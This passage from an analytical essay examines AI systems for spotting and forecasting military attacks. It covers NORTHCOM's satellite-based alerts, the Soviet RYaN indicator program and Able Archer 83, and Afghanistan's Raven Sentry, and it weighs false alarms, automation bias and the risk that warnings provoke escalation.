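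Five months after his July 2021 article, Tucker wrote about military build-ups again in Defense One's *This New AI Tool Can Help Spot an Imminent Invasion* (2021). The tool, from Orbital Insight, identified aircraft, ships and trucks in satellite images and alerted analysts to unusual numbers of them. The company tracked about 8,100 airfields, including minor ones that analysts had no time to watch. Tucker was more careful than in July. He asked whether Russia might "just" be staging an exercise near Ukraine, and an Orbital analyst suggested checking supply depots to see whether Russian forces could sustain an operation. He also explained that software learns to recognise jets more easily than mobile missile launchers because there are far fewer pictures of launchers.

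Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a blogger reposted Tucker's article under the title *How AI Helped Spot Imminent Russian Invasion* (Low, 2022). Tucker had written that the tool could help spot an invasion, but his article did not show that it had.

Later articles in Defense One and its sister publications also used the language of prediction for products that mostly detected things:

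- Defense One's *How AI Could Predict The Damage to Ukraine from Russian Missiles* (2023) described software from Scale AI that compared images of some 370,000 buildings to find damage that had already happened. The company hoped that predictions would come later.
- In Nextgov's *How AI is turning satellite imagery into a window on the future* (2024), the head of the satellite company Planet called existing analysis "mainly retroactive". He hoped that AI would one day warn of a drought that could lead to unrest. A rival, BlackSky, promoted a more modest improvement: its software counted objects as soon as an image came down, instead of days later.
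- Defense One's *Maxar launching AI-powered ‘predictive intelligence’ to spot crises before they happen* (2025) covered Sentry, which coordinates several companies' satellites to watch hundreds of sites. A Maxar official said that the parts already in use counted and classified vehicles, "laying the groundwork" for finding trends and anomalies.

Some of Tucker's recent work is closer to the pessimistic half of his 2014 argument. Defense One's author archive lists a report on how President Trump's emergency declaration in Washington, combined with new technology, would give the government broad new abilities to monitor citizens. Another argues that the real danger of military AI is worse human judgement. In August 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported officials' view that the information environment had become "much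 less transparent" and that AI would make it worse. By contrast, in 2014 Tucker expected more data to make the world easier to understand.

### The book and the July 2021 claim

Tucker's article on the Northern Command experiment does not mention *The Naked Future*, but the two share several ideas. Both describe predictions that depend on a growing supply of data from existing sensors. Krumm's model learned where a person usually was at a given hour, much as VanHerck's software learned how many cars a base usually had. In both the book and the article, the benefit comes from acting early, such as avoiding a cold or moving forces before a crisis.

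However, the power does not reach individuals in the way Tucker hoped. VanHerck's alerts went to military commands. Commercial satellites partly support Tucker's optimism, since Planet and Maxar let the public see Russian preparations that once only governments could have watched. But a few published images give people much less power than software that monitors hundreds of sites every day would.

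The larger difference is what each system has to predict. An office worker supplies about 250 working days of examples a year, while a country may prepare for a major attack once in decades. White (2026), in *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, an essay for the US Army War College, warns that predictive tools are vulnerable to deception and miss rare surprises. Krumm's volunteers had no reason to mislead him, but an air force that knows a satellite is counting the cars in its car park can tell crews to leave them at home, or fill the car park every month until the other side stops responding.

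## Doubts about forecasting an adversary's moves

At VanHerck's July 2021 briefing, a reporter asked whether the software might produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. VanHerck took the question to be about machines drawing two countries into a loop of escalation. According to the transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, the reporter was more worried that commanders would receive a flood of information while already holding "a biased perception" of an adversary's intentions. A commander who expects an attack may take a full car park as a sign that one is starting and move forces in response. The other side may then move its own forces, which seems to confirm what the commander expected.

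VanHerck first said that humans still made all the decisions, which does not answer a question about human assumptions. He argued more persuasively that the software would have "exactly the opposite" effect. He said commanders who learn of a move early can pick up the phone or position forces to deter it, instead of finding out when escalation may be the only option left.

This is convincing about the phone call. Positioning forces is riskier, because it calms things down only if the other side sees it as defensive, and a country that was just holding an exercise may well not. VanHerck's own examples include Space Command offering options to "hold at risk" a competitor's space capabilities. That means being ready to attack them, which would be especially hard to see as defensive.

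Whether moving forces in response to alerts prevents more conflicts than it starts depends heavily on how the other side reacts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 15 percent of the alerts reaching a commander are true, as in the earlier invented example, and that moving forces would prevent half of the real attacks. Moving forces after each of 100 alerts would then prevent 7.5 attacks. But 85 of the alerts would be false, and if moving forces provoked a conflict in about 9 percent of those cases, it would start about as many conflicts as it prevented. A phone call would probably prevent fewer attacks, but it would also provoke far fewer conflicts.

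VanHerck used the Russian build-up of spring 2021 to illustrate the value of three more days' notice. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) notes that Russia carried out a "surprise check" of its forces that April in response to supposedly aggressive moves by the United States and NATO. Moscow may have believed the moves were aggressive or only used them as a pretext, but either way the episode is some evidence that a state can easily present its opponent's precautions as a threat.

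The following winter was a fuller test of VanHerck's argument. From October 2021, US intelligence indicated that a major attack on Ukraine was likely. The secretary of state warned his Russian counterpart of "serious consequences", the director of the CIA visited Moscow, and Western governments released intelligence to the public. Early knowledge did not deter Russia from invading, and it did not obviously provoke the war, but it was very useful because it gave Ukraine's supporters months to send equipment and train Ukrainian troops.

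### Bajema's critique

In October 2021 Natasha Bajema, a national security analyst, published a broader critique of the experiments in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. She argued that the data on wars are scarce and biased, that the world is too complex to model, and that leaders would not be able to explain the software's outputs. She also warned that a government that acted pre-emptively could provoke the war it was trying to prevent. Keller (2021) introduced her article to readers of *Military & Aerospace Electronics* without mentioning any of these objections, and wrote that the idea "sounds like the ultimate form of deterrence".

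The shortage of data is a serious problem for forecasting invasions because there are few past cases to learn from. It matters less for change detection, which mainly needs examples of ordinary days, and a satellite can collect hundreds of those. Bias is harder to avoid because analysts choose which bases to watch and where to set the thresholds for unusual activity. If they watch one country much more closely than others, they will find more unusual activity there, which may strengthen the suspicion that led them to watch it.

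The best-known case against prediction on grounds of complexity is *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), which argues that the Pentagon's long-term forecasts consistently fail and that it should plan for them to fail. For example, the Pentagon designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then had to use them in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Danzig was writing about forecasts of years and decades, and he thought routine short-term predictions were generally right. A warning of a few days is short-term, but it is hardly routine if it depends on what a handful of leaders will decide.

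Whether leaders can explain an alert depends on how the software produces it. An alert that a base has 80 cars when it usually has 40 is easy to understand. A risk score that combines hundreds of signals is much harder to justify to a president or an ally. But combining signals is also the best way to reduce false alarms, so making a system more reliable may make its alerts harder to explain.

Bajema's first three objections therefore apply mostly to forecasting, while VanHerck mostly described detection. Her warning about provocation applies to both. Even if the software counts the aircraft correctly, a leader can misread why they are there and do something dangerous. She cited RYaN, a Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, as a historical comparison.

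### What RYaN counted

The name RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, announced the program internally in May 1981, when its leaders said they feared the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The fullest documentary source is *Forecasting Nuclear War*, in which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published translated files from the KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, with their own essays.

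The idea was that a government could not prepare for nuclear war without changing its routines. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed signs to look for in politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The catalogue eventually contained 292 indicators, among them:

- unusually full car parks at the White House and other government buildings
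- officials abruptly leaving dinners and receptions
- large blood drives, and the dispersal of blood banks
- the transfer of important documents to protected archives
- the mass slaughter of livestock

Some of RYaN's indicators were sensible. Jones points out that its watchers identified the aircraft from which a US president would govern during a nuclear war. Other indicators reflected Soviet habits more than American ones. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the KGB partly assumed that NATO would prepare for war the way the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would, by stockpiling oil and killing cattle.

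Fear then influenced how the KGB read the evidence. Its agents inside NATO headquarters learned the details of the alliance's crisis procedures, which NATO had designed to warn of a Soviet attack. This could have reassured Moscow, but the KGB concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to launch an attack of its own. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more. This closely resembles the loop that the reporter described to VanHerck.

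The KGB also lacked a good way of combining the signs. Fischer found no evidence that it ranked or weighted them, or that it had settled how many would mean war. In 1986 East German intelligence said it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators "to varying degree", but this figure does not show whether the monitoring worked.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks that August about a new KGB system for detecting war preparations. Jones recounts that a senior KGB officer told Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, that they had to solve "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators. Wolf added that analysts must constantly check whether events really amounted to a crisis.

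### How close war came in 1983

Historians disagree about whether RYaN helped bring war closer. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later said that during the exercise Moscow sent its European stations urgent telegrams suggesting that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House panel, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Jones, who has published a book of documents on the exercise, also believes that the Soviets feared a real attack.

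The main sceptical account is Miles's 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on archives across the former Warsaw Pact. Miles argues that RYaN could not have raised the alarm because it was still a research project on the use of computers in intelligence analysis. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Miles also shows that much of the evidence for a near-miss consists of Gordievsky's recollections, repeated in four books. Soviet officials do not mention the exercise in their memoirs, and those who discuss the dangers of the period point to the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner that September.

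Miles has the better case on RYaN itself. The files that Schaefer and colleagues published partly support him, since East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985. His evidence is less conclusive about how frightened Soviet leaders were, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Some Warsaw Pact forces did go on higher alert during Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, an intelligence chief with the US Air Forces in Europe, saw this and instructed American forces not to raise their readiness in response.

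Perroots's decision is a useful test of VanHerck's reply. He had early information about an adversary's forces and chose to do nothing provocative. VanHerck's list of responses would have allowed this, but it also included positioning forces. If Moscow really was afraid, positioning forces in November 1983 could have confirmed its fears.

RYaN is therefore a doubtful example of a warning system that almost started a war, and a better example of one that nobody could prove wrong. The KGB was still issuing monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack in April 1989, well after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the program had been reduced to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

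Northern Command's software would avoid one of RYaN's faults because it would count cars automatically rather than rely on officers who wanted to please their superiors. But people would still decide what the counts mean, and fear could distort their judgment as it did the KGB's.

### Raven Sentry

A more encouraging case comes from Afghanistan, where American intelligence officers built a system called Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial government centres. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who was chief of staff of the intelligence section at NATO's Kabul headquarters from July 2019 to July 2020, described the project in *Raven Sentry* (2024). Troops were leaving at the time, and the headquarters was losing many of the informants, aircraft and analysts it had relied on for warning.

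The system worked as follows:

1. Analysts used press reports to identify past attacks, then searched commercial satellite images and social media for what had happened nearby in the preceding weeks.
2. They labelled possible warning signs, such as movement along known insurgent routes, activity around certain mosques, or shopkeepers closing markets early.
3. Engineers trained the software on these cases and set it to watch for similar signs in 17 commercial data sources, as well as other public reporting.
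4. The software raised or lowered the risk according to background conditions. Attacks were more likely when it was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 Celsius), when it was dry, and when less than 30 percent of the moon was lit.
5. When the total risk crossed a threshold, the software issued a warning. This usually took several unusual signs at once.
6. Analysts compared the warning with other intelligence before anyone relied on it.

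Because all the inputs were unclassified, civilian engineers without security clearances could work on the system, and the Americans could share its warnings with Afghan forces.

Raven Sentry made forecasts in the strict sense, because it named a place and a period in advance. In one of Spahr's examples, it warned of a likely attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. Such a warning might also include an estimate of deaths, such as 41, with a range of 27 to 55. By October 2020 the analysts judged it about 70 percent accurate, and it began running full-time. In testing it had picked up more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, most of them over 48 hours ahead.

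These figures are much better than any Northern Command has published, but Spahr does not define "accuracy". It could mean that attacks followed 70 percent of the warnings, or that the system warned of 70 percent of the attacks, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. He also gives no false-alarm rate and does not say how many attacks the system missed in the tests. He compares tuning the system to tuning cancer screening, in which doctors accept some false positives to miss fewer cases.

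The length of the warning period matters too. If insurgents attacked a centre at random, about once a month on average, someone who picked any 12-day period without looking at the evidence would be right about a third of the time. Seventy percent would be a clear improvement, but readers need the rate of attacks at each centre to judge how large the improvement was.

Spahr also took part in the project he describes, and he plainly admires it. He left Kabul before it was fully running, though he interviewed analysts who had worked on it. The experiment ended with the war in August 2021, after less than a year of full operation.

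Even so, his account is believable, partly because the problem suited the method so well. Insurgents repeated themselves so closely that some attacks took place at the same spots, at the same time of year and with the same kinds of weapons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. However, the team's training data began with attacks that the press had covered, so the software had less chance to learn about those that journalists missed.

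### Automation bias and deception

Spahr's account also casts doubt on VanHerck's assurance that humans make the decisions, because people can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. Spahr cites the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, after the army had trained their operators to trust the automatic firing software. He also cites experiments in which radiologists often followed AI recommendations that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In Kabul the problem grew when new analysts arrived who had not seen Raven Sentry's early mistakes, so the team had to teach them about its weaknesses.

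The concern extends to the highest level of government. Erskine and Miller, introducing a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, expect AI to play a growing part in that decision. They think existing technology could do so through automated self-defence and through systems that advise human decision-makers. VanHerck's tools are of the second kind. Keeping a person in charge is a safeguard only if that person has the time, information and confidence to reject the advice.

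An adversary can also try to fool the software. Spahr recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres in the streets to obscure the view from American aircraft, and he expects future opponents to feed false data to AI systems. Requiring several kinds of evidence makes deception harder, because filling a car park is easier than faking a whole deployment.

### Watching Russia and China

Raven Sentry's success would carry over only partly to forecasting a major power's moves. Its designers had 18 years of data on a frequent kind of attack, but Russia and China seldom launch large wars and may not launch the next one the same way as the last.

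A major power is in one respect easier to watch than insurgents, who could hide among civilians. An army preparing to invade a large country needs tens of thousands of troops, along with fuel, ammunition and hospitals. Gustafson and colleagues describe how even journalists could follow the Russian build-up around Ukraine in commercial satellite images. Analysts grew more worried when units stayed in Belarus after an exercise and when supporting units arrived. Northern Command's software could plausibly detect such changes early.

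It was much harder to tell whether and when Russia would attack. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January 2022, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, but it came on 24 February. These errors were small compared with months of warning, but they would matter to a commander who had to decide which day to move forces. They were also hard to avoid, because once troops are in position, a government can order an attack a few hours beforehand. US intelligence correctly judged that Vladimir Putin would leave his decision until the last minute.

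People looking at the same build-up also reached different conclusions. French military intelligence had a clear view of the Russian forces but thought an invasion was unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. It was right about the harm, but Putin invaded anyway. The KGB had made a similar error in the other direction by assuming that NATO would behave as the Warsaw Pact would.

Under RYaN, the KGB watched blood banks for signs of a nuclear attack that nobody was planning. In early 2022, American officials treated the movement of blood supplies towards the Ukrainian border as a key sign of a real invasion. The indicator was much the same, but in 2022 there was also an enormous army at the border, and US officials said that their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. Fischer believes that the KGB relied on counting visible things because, despite its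 agents at NATO headquarters, it had nobody placed to report an American decision to attack. Such counts can show what an adversary is able to do, but it usually takes other evidence to show what the adversary intends.

The software would have very little to count before some attacks. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961), US intelligence agencies judged that they might learn of a Soviet intention to attack only a few hours ahead, if at all. They expected little improvement from better intelligence techniques, because missiles were replacing forces that needed visible preparation. They still thought physical preparations might give some warning. The same limit applies today to missiles that are always ready to fire, even if a computer reads the images quickly.

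A false alarm about Russia or China could also do more harm. In Afghanistan, a mistaken warning might waste an analyst's afternoon or send a surveillance aircraft to the wrong district, so the team could tolerate a sensitive system. An equally sensitive system would be dangerous if commanders moved bombers after each warning, because those countries would see the movements.
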